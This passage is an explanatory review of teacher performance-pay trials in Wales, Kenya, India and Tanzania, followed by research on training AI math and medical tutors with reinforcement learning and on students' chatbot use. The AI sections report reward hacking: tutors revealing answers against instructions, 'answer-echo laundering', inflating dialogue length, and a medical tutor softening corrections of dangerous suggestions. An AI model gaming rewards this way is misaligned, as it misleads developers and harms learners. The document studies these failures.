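A better check would be a test with no stakes for schools in either country. The international PISA tests come closest, but they had no separate results for Wales until 2006, so nobody can compare Welsh scores from before and after the tables ended. Welsh 15-year-olds were 11 points behind English ones in mathematics in 2006 and 21 points behind in 2009, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 100. The wider gap is consistent with a real loss of learning, though the two countries' policies had diverged in other ways by then.

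A GCSE grade can get a student into a college course even if it overstates what the student knows, just as an inflated Regents score could earn a New York student a diploma. The Welsh students who missed out on grades therefore probably lost something of value, whether or not they had learned less. Burgess and colleagues had no data on what schools might have gained in return, such as broader teaching or better teacher morale. The Welsh government changed its policy after the 2009 PISA results, and in 2011 it began placing secondary schools in public bands by performance.

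## Kenya and India: two randomised trials of paying teachers for scores

Burgess and colleagues had to assume that Welsh and English schools would have progressed equally if Wales had kept its league tables, and Dee and Jacob made a similar assumption about American states. A randomised trial doesn't need such an assumption because a lottery decides which schools get the policy. The two groups can still differ by chance, but researchers can calculate how large such a difference is likely to be. Other changes during the trial, such as a new curriculum or an economic boom, should affect both groups alike.

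Researchers can also use the lottery to compare two versions of a policy. But the main trials offered teachers bonuses worth a few weeks' pay and threatened nobody with dismissal, so they provide much stronger evidence about rewards than about the kind of fear that led Atlanta's teachers to cheat.

### Suits and tea sets in western Kenya

In 1998 a Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered prizes to the teachers of 50 rural primary schools in western Kenya, chosen by lottery from 100 that the education ministry considered particularly in need of help. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) compared these schools with the other 50 over two years. The ministry based teachers' pay mainly on education and experience and rarely dismissed anyone. On a typical day, about 20% of teachers were absent.

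The prizes depended on a school's average score in the district's exams for grades 4 to 8. Half went to the schools with the highest scores and half to those that had improved most, and 24 of the 50 schools won a prize. Every teacher of those grades in a winning school received the same prize. The prizes ranged from bed linen and a blanket worth about $26 to a suit worth $51, or 21 to 43% of a month's salary.

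To avoid rewarding schools for losing weak students, the charity counted every student enrolled in February 1998, including those who later dropped out. It gave students 15 marks out of 100 for a missed multiple-choice exam, less than the 25 or so they would have earned by guessing, and zero for a missed English essay.

The charity also gave students its own exams, with no prizes attached, as an audit test. The table shows how far ahead of the other schools the prize schools were.

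| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year after the prizes ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | 0.13 SD | 0.22 SD | 0.03 SD |
| Students taking the district exams (percentage points) | 6.4 | 7.0 | −0.5 |
| District exam scores | 0.05 SD | 0.14 SD | 0.08 SD |
| Charity's exam scores | 0.05 SD | −0.02 SD | too few schools |

Most of the second-year gain on the prize formula came from persuading more students to take the exams. In a school with 100 students, for example, 59 would normally take them, with an average mark of 38. A student who stayed away counted as about 13 marks on average across the seven subjects, so each extra student added about 25 marks to the school's total. Seven extra students added about 176. The other 59 scored 1.66 marks higher on average, which added 98. Attendance therefore accounted for about 64% of the gain.

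Taking the exams cost a family about $2, which is probably why so many students had missed them. The penalty for absence prevented the sort of exclusion seen in El Paso, but it also let schools raise their score by getting more students to take the exams, without improving teaching. The dropout rate did not change.

Teachers in the prize schools were no more likely to turn up for work. Three-quarters of those interviewed said the prizes had led them to set more homework, but their students reported no more homework than students elsewhere. Head teachers did report more exam-preparation sessions outside normal lessons. On the charity's 1999 English test, the prize schools' advantage was larger on four hard multiple-choice questions than on 70 fill-in-the-blank questions. Four questions are not many, but one would expect this result if the extra sessions taught students never to leave a multiple-choice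 answer blank.

Glewwe and colleagues conclude that the gains were mostly narrow. The evidence supports this, though less firmly than the table might suggest. The effect on the charity's second-year exams, which were mostly fill-in-the-blank, has a margin of error running from a loss of 0.14 SD to a gain of 0.11 SD, so some wider learning is possible. The difference between the effects on the two sets of exams could also be due to chance. After the prizes ended, exam attendance returned to normal and the gain on the formula disappeared. The remaining 0.08 SD on the district exams is too imprecise to show whether students kept all of their earlier gains or none.

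### Cash for every point in Andhra Pradesh

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a trial of cash bonuses for teachers in 300 government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, starting in 2005. In 100 schools, each teacher's bonus depended on the progress of that teacher's own students. In another 100, all teachers received the same bonus, based on the whole school's progress. The remaining 100 had no bonuses.

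A teacher earned 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement above five in the class's average score in mathematics and Telugu, the local language. If a class improved from 30% to 42%, its teacher earned 7 × 500 = 3,500 rupees, a little under half a month's salary. The researchers set the five-point threshold because students took the first test just after the summer holiday, when they had forgotten some of what they knew. The researchers dropped the threshold in the second year. Bonuses averaged about 3% of annual pay.

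In the first year, a child who missed the final test counted as having made no progress, and in the second year as having fallen five points. Five points was the largest fall counted for any child, so a teacher never gained by keeping a weak student away. Outside teams gave the tests, checked each child's identity and had the papers marked centrally the same day. About 30% of the questions were "conceptual", meaning they tested a familiar skill in an unfamiliar way. The rest were "mechanical" and resembled textbook exercises.

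After two years, students in the bonus schools were ahead in all four subjects tested, including the two that earned no bonus.

| Subject | Bonus? | Gain after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | 0.27 SD |
| Telugu | Yes | 0.17 SD |
| Social studies | No | 0.18 SD |
| Science | No | 0.11 SD |

In Chicago, students had improved much more on basic calculation than on complex problems. In Andhra Pradesh, they improved on both conceptual and mechanical questions, with no significant difference between the two. They gained 4.2 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 3.7 on written-answer questions. The gain was nearly as large on new questions as on repeated ones, so drilling students on old papers can't explain the results.

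The progress in science and social studies seems to have come from better reading and arithmetic. Once Muralidharan and Sundararaman accounted for each student's progress in mathematics and Telugu, being in a bonus school made almost no further difference to the other two subjects. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that students may instead have learned exam technique that helped with any multiple-choice question. Exam technique may have contributed, but it would not have helped much with written answers.

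Unlike the Kenyan trial, the Indian trial did not include a separate, no-stakes test of mathematics or Telugu. The conceptual questions were on the test that decided bonuses, so teachers had a reason to prepare students for those too.

Observers who visited the schools unannounced saw no change in teachers' behaviour. Teachers were absent 25% of the time in bonus schools and 23% in the others, and were actively teaching 42% and 43% of the time. But in interviews, 64% of teachers in bonus schools said they had made special preparations for the tests, compared with 32% elsewhere. Teachers in bonus schools were also about twice as likely to report giving practice tests and three times as likely to report teaching extra classes after school, which observers visiting during school hours would have missed. The Kenyan homework reports are a reason to distrust such answers, but the students of Indian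 teachers who reported extra classes made more progress.

The researchers gave another 200 schools either an extra teacher or a grant for materials, worth about as much as the individual bonuses. After two years those schools were ahead by 0.09 SD, compared with 0.22 SD for the bonus schools, so money alone was not responsible for the larger gain.

In 2012 Muralidharan reported results after five years. Children whose teachers could earn individual bonuses throughout primary school were ahead by 0.54 SD in mathematics, 0.35 SD in Telugu, 0.52 SD in science and 0.30 SD in social studies. Group bonuses had smaller effects. Only children who started first grade in 2005 could have had all five years, so these results come from one year group. Their teachers were still earning bonuses, so the figures don't show how much the children would have kept afterwards. But such large gains in science and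 social studies, which didn't count towards the bonuses, would be surprising if the early gains had been mostly exam technique.

### Why the results differed

On the exams used to award bonuses, group rewards had similar effects in the two countries. Kenya's prizes went to whole schools, and scores on the district exams rose by 0.14 SD in the second year. In India, group bonuses raised scores by 0.15 SD and individual bonuses by 0.28 SD. The use of group or individual bonuses is the only possible explanation for the countries' different results that either trial tested by random assignment. If both types worked equally well, a gap as large as India's would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The gap may be larger in bigger schools, where each teacher has less influence on the average score. The Indian schools typically had three teachers, and the Kenyan schools had 12.

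It is harder to explain why India's gains extended to unfamiliar questions and other subjects, but a difference in the tests is a plausible reason. Kenya's district exams closely imitated the national school-leaving exam and were almost entirely multiple-choice. The largest gains there were in geography, history and Christian religion, where memorising facts probably helps most. Teachers in Andhra Pradesh had less idea what to drill. Neither trial gave different tests to different schools, so this explanation is an inference.

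The two programmes also treated absent students more differently than their similar rules suggest. In Kenya, getting one more student to the exam was worth 25 marks, far more than a teacher could expect to add by teaching that student better. In India, a teacher lost only the absent child's likely progress, plus five points in the second year, and just 7% of students missed the first year's tests. Indian teachers therefore had little to gain except by raising scores. The Kenyan data show how much exam attendance contributed to the formula, but not whether teachers would have taught better if they couldn't gain marks by raising attendance.

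Both schemes counted every student, so that can't explain why their results differed. It may explain why teachers in India didn't neglect weak students as those in Chicago did, since Indian children gained at least 0.1 SD whatever their starting score. But Kenya paid only the winning schools, which gave a school with no hope of a prize no reason to try, while an Indian teacher earned something for every extra point.

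Outsiders ran the Indian tests, while the monitors in Kenya were often teachers from other schools. At one prize school, teachers colluded with the monitors to let students cheat, and the charity disqualified the school for that year. The Indian trial had two cases of cheating. With so little cheating in either country, test security probably explains little of the difference between the two trials, though neither trial varied it.

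Another possible explanation is slack, meaning how much more work teachers could reasonably do. Muralidharan and Sundararaman add slack to the multitask model, in which a bonus can draw effort away from unmeasured work. Suppose an hour of good teaching adds one unit of learning and an hour of drilling adds half a unit. A teacher who does 10 hours of good teaching responds to a bonus by doing 8 hours of it and 12 of drilling. Learning rises from 10 units to 8 + 6 = 14. A teacher who already does 30 hours of good teaching and has no more time can add drilling only by replacing good teaching. If 12 of those hours go to drilling, learning falls from 30 units to 18 + 6 = 24.

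Teachers were often absent in both Kenya and India, so slack doesn't explain why those trials differed. It may help explain why two American trials found no gain. One offered school-wide bonuses in New York. In the other, Matthew Springer and colleagues offered mathematics teachers in Nashville, Tennessee, up to $15,000 a year, so small rewards can't be the whole reason. Social Programs That Work, which reviews policy trials, warns that the Indian results may not apply where teachers work harder and students know more. But the American schemes also had different rules, and nobody has randomised how hard teachers work at the start. Later American research is more favourable. NCTQ's *What are the long-term effects of teacher performance pay on student outcomes?* (2023) reports that researchers have found a positive relationship overall between performance pay and student outcomes.

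### Ranking students against their equals

A bonus based on average progress still has a weakness, because five points may be much easier to gain from one starting score than from another. *Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2012) proposed a scheme that avoids this. The authority groups students who had similar scores at the start of the year, ranks them within each group at the end, and pays teachers according to their students' ranks. A weak student who outscores 70% of similarly weak students earns the teacher as much as a strong student who outscores 70% of similarly strong ones.

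The scheme uses only the order of the scores, so the authority can write a new test each year without putting it on the same scale as the last one. Teachers then have no particular version of the test to prepare for. But ranks can't show whether students as a whole are learning more, because the average rank is the same every year. Barlevy and Neal (2011) suggested using a separate test without stakes to track overall learning.

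They also proved that, under certain conditions, the scheme leads teachers to give each student the amount of effort that is best for society. One condition is that teachers believe the contests are fair.

### The Tanzanian comparison

*Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, 2023) compared pay for percentile with a simpler scheme in 180 Tanzanian primary schools. A lottery put 60 schools in each scheme and left 60 without bonuses. Both schemes covered grades 1 to 3 and had a budget of about $3 per student.

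Under pay for percentile, a teacher earned $1.77 in each subject for a student in the top 1% of the group and $0.89 for one in the middle. An absent student ranked last and earned the teacher nothing. Under the simpler scheme, teachers earned money for each basic skill a student passed, such as counting, subtraction or reading a sentence. The organisers divided a fixed budget for each skill by the number of students who passed, so teachers earned more per pass on harder skills. A pass in first-grade counting was worth $0.24 and one in third-grade multiplication was worth $1.74.

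Theory predicted that pay for percentile would produce more learning. The table shows the gains after two years, compared with schools without bonuses.

| Scheme | Test that decided the bonuses | Test without stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Several skill thresholds | 0.22 SD | 0.10 SD |
| Pay for percentile | 0.13 SD | 0.04 SD |

The last figure is too small to distinguish from zero. The differences between the schemes could also be due to chance, so the thresholds did at least as well but may not have done better. They were cheaper to run, because the organisers did not need to track each child's scores from year to year.

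Mbiti and colleagues think the gains were larger on the test with stakes because students tried harder on it. Narrow preparation is a less likely reason, since the two tests had very similar content and question types. But that similarity also made the test without stakes a weak audit test, because it would not have shown the loss if teachers had neglected everything outside that content. Scores in science, which earned no bonus, did not fall.

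The thresholds did not lead to triage. By the second year, students had gained about equally whatever their starting score, and results did not bunch just above the pass marks. Having several pass marks could reasonably explain this. In the made-up class from Chicago, Ben was too far below the only pass mark to be worth a teacher's time, but with several he would probably have been close to one. The trial can't confirm this explanation because no Tanzanian school had a single threshold.

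Teachers' expectations may explain why pay for percentile did no better. Most teachers understood their scheme, but a contest against strangers across the country makes a bonus hard to predict. Teachers paid by percentile expected about 430,000 shillings and those paid by threshold about 525,000, but the average bonus was about 226,000.

*Pay by Design*, by Loyalka and colleagues, describes a trial in 216 rural Chinese schools in which pay for percentile raised scores more than bonuses based on a class's average score or average gain. This is consistent with the Tanzanian result, because neither of the Chinese alternatives used skill thresholds. *The impact of pay-for-percentile incentive on low-achieving students in rural China* reports another trial, in which teachers could earn more by helping weak students. Those students gained 0.15 SD, compared with 0.10 SD for students overall.

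In Uganda, by contrast, pay for percentile had no overall effect. Mbiti and colleagues report that students gained only in schools with textbooks, so a bonus may achieve little where teachers lack the resources to respond to it.

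## AI tutors trained on a simulated student's test result

In the Kenyan, Indian and Tanzanian trials, teachers could earn extra pay if their students' scores rose. Developers can use reinforcement learning to tie an AI tutor's behaviour to scores more tightly than any bonus could. In this kind of training, a model generates many responses, and each is assigned a number called a reward, which can be a student's test result. The training software then makes high-reward responses more likely in future.

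Developers have a good reason to train tutors this way. Companies train most language models to answer questions, so a model used as a tutor tends to give the student the solution instead of helping the student reach it. Researchers call this answer handover, or leakage. Instructions to behave like a tutor only partly prevent it. Training a model to imitate tutoring dialogues is another option, but in one experiment it lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems from 87% to 80%, while reinforcement learning lowered it by less than a percentage point.

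The main danger of reinforcement learning is reward hacking, earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes models that learn to get high scores from whatever evaluates them instead of doing the task. The Texarkana contractors did much the same when they taught children the answers to the final test.

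### From dialogue to update

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) describes that experiment, in which researchers at ETH Zurich trained a small language model to tutor mathematics. A training run needed about 16,000 dialogues, far too many to hold with real children, so a second language model played the student. Each round of training had four steps.

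1. The tutor and the simulated student discuss a problem that the student usually gets wrong, for up to 16 turns. They do this eight times, and the dialogues differ because both models choose their words partly at random.
2. After each dialogue, the student writes eight solutions to the same problem, with the dialogue still in view. The share of correct answers is the solve rate.
3. A third language model acts as a judge. It checks whether the tutor gave too much away and whether its messages were short, natural and helpful. The software combines the verdict with the solve rate into one reward for the whole dialogue.
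4. The software compares each dialogue's reward with the average of the eight. It makes the tutor's words in the better dialogues slightly more probable and its words in the worse ones slightly less so.

The software repeats this for about 2,000 problems, in batches of 16. Training changes only the tutor. The student model "learns" only in the sense that it can refer to the dialogue when it takes the test.

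The last step does not depend on why a dialogue scored well. If a tutor asks three good questions and then gives away the answer, and the dialogue earns an above-average reward, the step makes all of those messages more probable.

### The price of giving the answer away

The reward was

*r* = *s* + (*p* − 1)λ

where *s* is the solve rate and *p* is the judge's verdict, 1 if it accepted the teaching on every count and 0 if it did not. λ is a penalty weight that the researchers chose. An accepted dialogue earns its solve rate, and a rejected one earns its solve rate minus λ.

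Suppose a tutor states the answer, the student then gets all eight solutions right, and the judge rejects the dialogue. In another dialogue, the tutor only gives hints, the student gets five of the eight right, and the judge accepts. With λ at zero, the rewards are 1 and 0.625, so training favours stating the answer. Raising λ to 0.5 cuts the first reward to 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged, so training favours hints. But if the problem is hard and hints produce only three correct solutions, the reward for hints is 0.375, and training favours stating the answer again. Training favours stating the answer whenever doing so raises the solve rate by more than λ.

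Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a separate tutor for each of several weights and tested them on 500 new problems. The gain in the table is the student's solve rate after the dialogue minus its solve rate before.

| Tutor | Dialogues with answer handover | Gain in solve rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3% | 11.3 |
| λ = 0 | 89.5% | 36.2 |
| λ = 0.5 | 25.1% | 30.9 |
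| λ = 0.75 | 10.6% | 25.3 |
| λ = 1.0 | 18.4% | 24.7 |
| λ = 1.25 | 15.1% | 29.1 |
| λ = 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 |

Without a penalty, the tutor gave the answer away in nine dialogues out of ten, although its instructions said never to reveal it. Anyone who saw only the last column would have picked this tutor as the best teacher. The student could see the tutor's solution while taking the test, so the 36-point gain largely measures how well a language model can copy.

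The penalty worked quite well. At a weight of 1.5, the tutor gave away far fewer answers than the untrained model and still produced almost twice the gain. Handover didn't fall steadily as the weight rose, which may reflect chance differences between training runs. It also never reached zero, even at weights of 1 or more, where a rejected dialogue can't score higher than an accepted one. This is possibly because each dialogue is compared only with others about the same problem. If the judge rejects all eight, they all lose the same amount, and the software reinforces them based on solve rate alone.

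The researchers also trained a tutor on the judge's verdicts alone. It gave away answers in only 3.4% of dialogues, but the student's gain was 7.6 points, less than before training. LearnLM 2.0, a Google model built for education, had similar results. It gave away answers in 0.9% of dialogues, and the gain was 4.3 points. A tutor can satisfy a judge of teaching style without helping the student much, so neither half of the reward was enough by itself.

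The judge could also miss mathematical errors, because neither of its two sets of instructions included checking the mathematics. The paper's own example of good guidance uses a problem in which someone means to square a number on a calculator but presses the square-root key and gets 9. The number was 81, so the right answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor says that the answer is 81, adds that "we're not giving the answer away", then asks the student for the answer and congratulates the student on working it out alone. This mistake would have shown up in the solve rate, which depends on the correct answer.

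### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

When the student is tested on the tutored problem with the solution in view, the tutor can earn more reward by giving the solution away, and the penalty for doing so has to outweigh that gain. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tried to remove the gain in *The Assistance Dilemma* by changing the test. Macina and Sachan had also worked on the earlier study, which used the same model as its simulated student.

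Their first change was to test the student on a new problem that needs the same method. After a dialogue about the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, for example, the student has to find the sum for 34,034. The answers are 53 and 50, so memorising the first doesn't help with the second. Their second change was to replace everything the tutor said with the word "hidden" before the test, so the student could see only what it had written itself.

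The main part of the reward was the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (solve rate after − solve rate before) / (1 − solve rate before)

If the student solves the new problem in 4 of 16 attempts before the dialogue and 8 of 16 after it, the gain is (0.5 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.33. The reward was also lower for long-winded tutors.

The third change replaced the adjustable penalty with two pass-or-fail conditions, called gates. A judge checked that everything the tutor said was correct and that it had not given away the solution. A dialogue that failed either condition received a reward of −0.2, whatever the gain. A tutor failed the second condition if it named the key method before the student had attempted anything, even in a question.

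Macina and colleagues trained four versions of a small tutor, one with the full design and three that each lacked one part, to see what each part contributed. The last column shows how often an automatic scorer preferred the tutor's next message to the one a human teacher wrote at the same point in a tutoring dialogue.

| Version | Answer handover | Gain on a new problem | Preferred to the human teacher |
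|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 31% | 0.25 | 78% |
| Without the two gates | 61% | 0.23 | 65% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 13% | 0.24 | 65% |
| Tested on the tutored problem | 47% | 0.23 | 56% |

The 13% is unreliable because that tutor often ran out of space while reasoning and sent the student an empty message, which can't contain an answer.

Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often, yet the student's gain was almost the same. The gains therefore could not distinguish teaching from giving away the solution. The new test seemed to improve the tutoring in other ways, since the scorer gave considerably lower scores to tutors trained without it.

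### Why a better test was not enough

Training discourages a behaviour only if it earns less reward than the alternatives. If a dialogue with handover and one without it both produce a gain of 0.24, neither is better than average, so the update leaves the tutor's habits roughly unchanged, and a model built to answer questions keeps answering them. The new test removed the advantage handover had under the 2025 design, but didn't penalise it. With the gates, handover earns −0.2 instead of 0.24, so every comparison with a dialogue without handover discourages it.

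Handover can produce a gain even when the student can't see the tutor's words during the test, because the student can still see its own. If the tutor explains the whole method and the student restates it, the restatement is available during the test and works just as well with different numbers. During development, the researchers saw tutors state the answer and ask the student to repeat it, which they call "answer-echo laundering". The correctness check also rejected tutors that dictated the student's lines.

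Some of the gain didn't depend on teaching. Two older models that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of dialogues still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, apparently because the student benefits from seeing its own earlier attempts. Some tutors also filled turns with empty chat while the student improved unaided.

The simulated student is a further problem. Macina and colleagues designed the test around evidence that people remember what they work out better than what they read. But a language model that takes the test with its notes in context doesn't need to remember anything, so it can use a copied method as well as one it worked out. Being handed the method does the model no harm, so even a perfect test would show none. A child who copied the method might do well five minutes later and badly the following week.

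The new problem is also very close to the old one. Using it prevents the crudest form of teaching to the test, which is giving out the answers, but a student who can solve both problems may still know little other mathematics.

The researchers trained each version only once, using the smallest of the four model sizes. The difference between 31% and 61% is much too large to be explained by the choice of test problems, but another training run might give different figures. The version without gates lacked both the bar on handover and the correctness check, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the difference.

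The gates had less effect on a larger model. The biggest tutor gave away the solution in 9% of dialogues both before and after training, though its student's gain rose from 0.22 to 0.29. A mid-sized tutor from an older model family gave away the solution in 98% of dialogues before training and 32% after.

Handover rates from the two ETH studies are not comparable. The same untrained model gave away 29% of answers in the 2025 study and 93% in the 2026 study, which used a different judge and apparently a much broader definition of handover. People can therefore learn little from a low rate that a developer advertises unless they know what the judge counted as handover.

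### The request that disappeared

Macina and colleagues never told the tutor which teaching techniques to use, so the techniques it used after training show which ones the reward favoured. They tested the largest tutor on 100 situations from real tutoring sessions, with a different simulated student, and had an AI judge sort its messages into 13 types.

| Type of message | Before training | After training |
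|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify a step | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |

Most teachers would approve of these changes. The gates directly penalised supplying answers, but the reward had no term for justification. The researchers think justification became more common because a student who justifies a step writes down reasoning that is still visible during the test. By comparison, the human tutors in the original sessions told students answers or solved steps with them in about 29% of their moves.

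Good tutors gradually withdraw their help and ask students to work alone, but such requests fell to 0.0% after training. Working alone helps students later, when they meet other problems without a tutor. Each training dialogue covered one problem and ended with a test, so asking the student to work alone used up a turn and earned no reward for any later benefit. Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher similarly neglects thinking skills because the bonus depends on something else. Encouragement, which also earned no reward, was rare before and after training.

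This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by training a tutor over several problems in a row. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that frequent rewards are easy to learn from but also easy to game, while delayed results are closer to real learning but noisier. That noise would make a longer test difficult, because if a student does well a month later, it is hard to know which of a hundred messages helped.

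### Early diagnoses and gentle corrections

Reward hacking can be more dangerous in medicine. *ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tutor that is meant to lead groups of medical students to a diagnosis by asking questions during simulated ward rounds. The paper describes two failures from early experiments with simpler rewards.

When the reward gave more weight to whether the group eventually reached the right diagnosis, the tutor revealed it too soon, and the group got there without examining the evidence. Giving more weight to friendliness made the tutor too agreeable, and it sometimes softened or skipped a correction after a student suggested something dangerous. Friendliness is close to the approval ratings that makers of commercial chatbots collect, so this second failure isn't limited to medicine. He and colleagues give no figures for how often either failure happened.

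The final reward scored the teaching process separately from the outcome and added a veto. Any response that was medically wrong, unsafe or badly structured received −15, however pleasant or instructive it was. The veto applied to 8–12% of responses early in training and to fewer than 2% later.

They also trained a tutor without the veto. On a ten-point scale, an AI judge gave it 6.92 for medical professionalism and safety, compared with 8.26 for the full version. The two versions scored almost the same for teaching strategy, at 8.30 and 8.33, so a supervisor who assessed only the teaching would have missed the difference.

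Two hundred medical students also tried the finished tutor and rated it 8.61 out of 10 on average, slightly higher than o3, a general-purpose OpenAI model. But they rated how good the teaching seemed, and nobody tested what they had learned. An overly agreeable tutor might also get high ratings, so this is weak evidence that the veto solved the problem.

### Eight criteria instead of one

Campbell's remedy for a corrupted indicator was to use several imperfect ones. PEARL, a mathematics tutor from the University of Science and Technology of China and the company iFLYTEK, comes close to this. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, had an AI judge score every dialogue on eight criteria:

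- correct mathematics
- not giving the answer away
- finishing the job
- keeping explanations manageable
- guiding by questions
- prompting reflection
- adapting to the student
- emotional support

A simple average gives more influence to criteria whose scores vary more. If scores for handover range from 0.1 to 0.9 within a group of dialogues and scores for emotional support only from 0.7 to 0.9, handover will mostly decide which dialogues rank highest. Chang and colleagues therefore subtracted the group's average from each score and divided by the standard deviation, one criterion at a time, before averaging the eight results. They also rounded the scores to five levels so that the division would not magnify trivial differences. The drawback of treating the criteria equally is that sound mathematics counts for no more than a warm tone. However, a dialogue that the tutor left incomplete received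 no credit on any criterion.

An outside AI judge scored the tutor on eight criteria. The score for not giving answers away rose from 41.1 to 76.5 out of 100, the average across all eight rose from 69.1 to 84.2, and no score fell.

As a side effect, the training lengthened dialogues from 6.8 rounds to 16.7, and none of the eight criteria prevented this. Longer conversations have more room for guiding questions and reflection, which probably explains the growth, though Chang and colleagues don't say so. When they added a penalty for extra turns, the length fell to 6.9 rounds and the score for guidance by questions dropped from 93.3 to 88.6, so some of the earlier score may have come from length alone. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), another survey, warns that every component developers add to a reward gives the model something new to exploit.

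Chang and colleagues used one AI judge for training and another for evaluation, which allows a comparison like the one between a state test and an audit test. PEARL scored slightly higher than GPT-5.1, a much larger commercial model, with the training judge (92.9 to 91.8), but slightly lower with the evaluation judge (84.2 to 85.7). Experienced teachers, who compared pairs of dialogues without knowing which tutor had produced them, preferred GPT-5.1 in 52% of cases and PEARL in 38%.

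PEARL's improvement over its starting point held up much better. It gained 13 points according to the training judge and 15 according to the outside judge, and the teachers preferred it to the untrained model in 64% of cases. The two judges are not fully independent because the training judge learned from scores given by an earlier version of the outside judge's model. The teachers' preference is therefore the best evidence that the tutoring improved, at least as teachers judge it.

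### How much a simulated student resembles a real one

All four tutors were trained on simulated students or on dialogues with them, and three of the four taught only mathematics. If the simulated student responds to teaching in ways that real students don't, training will favour whatever works on the simulation. Adak and colleagues warn that this can happen unnoticed. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) reports that hardly any research has thoroughly checked how closely simulated students resemble real ones.

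It is easier to make a simulated student sound like a real one than learn like one. When Chang and colleagues asked experts to tell real students' replies from their simulator's, the experts were right 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that fluency brings new threats to validity. A convincing reply is no evidence that the simulated student would learn from the same explanations a child would.

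*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a simulator makes a particular person's mistakes. When GPT-5.4 was asked to play as individual chess players, it chose the move the player had made in the real game in 23% of cases. A simulator trained for the study on players' records did so in 51%.

They then trained two chess tutors, one against each kind of simulated player. Human experts rated the tutor trained against the more faithful simulated player as more accurate, better at guiding and more personal. This suggests that a more realistic simulated player produces a better tutor, although the experts judged the advice, not whether anyone's chess improved.

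Yang and colleagues also scored simulators on how readily they switched to the correct move after advice, and theirs, the better simulator, did so 91% of the time. This shows that the simulator can follow advice, but not whether the real player would have followed it. A tutor trained with such a compliant simulated student gets little reward for checking whether its explanation made sense.

The ETH researchers' simulated student makes its own mistakes in mathematics rather than pretending to be confused. But it never gets bored or forgets last week's lesson, and it can't decide to stop trying. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that the proper measure would be a delayed test of whether students can apply what they learned. Some researchers have used reinforcement learning with real students. In one such study, a five-month school trial, software that chose practice problems raised unaided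 exam results. Such evidence is still uncommon. Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of AI tutoring and found that 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, while only 34 measured any later result for the learner or the task.

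## AI help in real coursework: marks with the tool and tests without it

Most of the AI tools that students use for coursework are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which nobody trained to raise students' scores. Still, a homework mark is a proxy for what a student has learned, and a chatbot that supplies the answers can raise the mark without any learning. To find out how often this happens, researchers compare AI-assisted marks with results on a test that students take without the tool. That test serves the same purpose as the audit tests in Texas and Kentucky.

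### Three groups in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. In autumn 2023, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum. In each session the teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked on practice problems and took a closed-book exam. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

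The researchers assigned each class to one of three groups, which differed only in what students could use during the practice period. The first group had textbooks and notes. The second also had a chat window running GPT-4, with a short prompt telling it to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions. The third used GPT-4 with a much longer prompt, written with help from teachers, that contained the solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. This prompt also told the model to give hints without revealing the full solution.

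The table shows average marks out of 100, adjusted for students' earlier grades.

| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4 with hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with plain GPT-4 scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice but 17% lower (about 0.2 SD) in the exam. Students with the hint version scored 127% higher in practice but no higher in the exam, and the margin of error rules out an exam gain of more than about 0.08 SD. A teacher who saw only the practice marks would have thought that both tools helped and that the hint version helped much more.

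Asking the students would not have corrected this impression, because those with plain GPT-4 did not think they had learned less, and those with the hint version thought it had significantly improved their exam performance.

Plain GPT-4 seems to have harmed learning because students copied its solutions without absorbing them, rather than because it taught them wrong methods. When Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. But its reasoning errors lowered marks on the practice problem and had no clear effect on the matching exam problem, as one would expect from copying. Arithmetic errors lowered practice marks about as much as reasoning errors, although a high-school student who was following the working should often have caught them. The chat records also support this explanation, since the most common message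 to plain GPT-4 was a request for the answer, which it gave despite having no reward for doing so.

GPT-4 came out in early 2023 and is far weaker than current models, which rarely get school mathematics wrong. Its mistakes lowered the practice marks, so students with a current chatbot would probably gain more than 48% in practice. They might not do better in the exam, because the harm seems to have come from copying, and students can copy a correct solution just as easily. A current model may also be a better tutor than the 2023 hint version, so the lack of an exam gain in that group is weak evidence about what a good AI tutor can do today.

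### Word problems and graph problems

The Turkish researchers decided who could use the chatbot and tested students minutes later. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of how students had used whatever chatbots were available to them over several years. They used records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. ALEKS sets students problems suited to their level and did not add its own chatbot.

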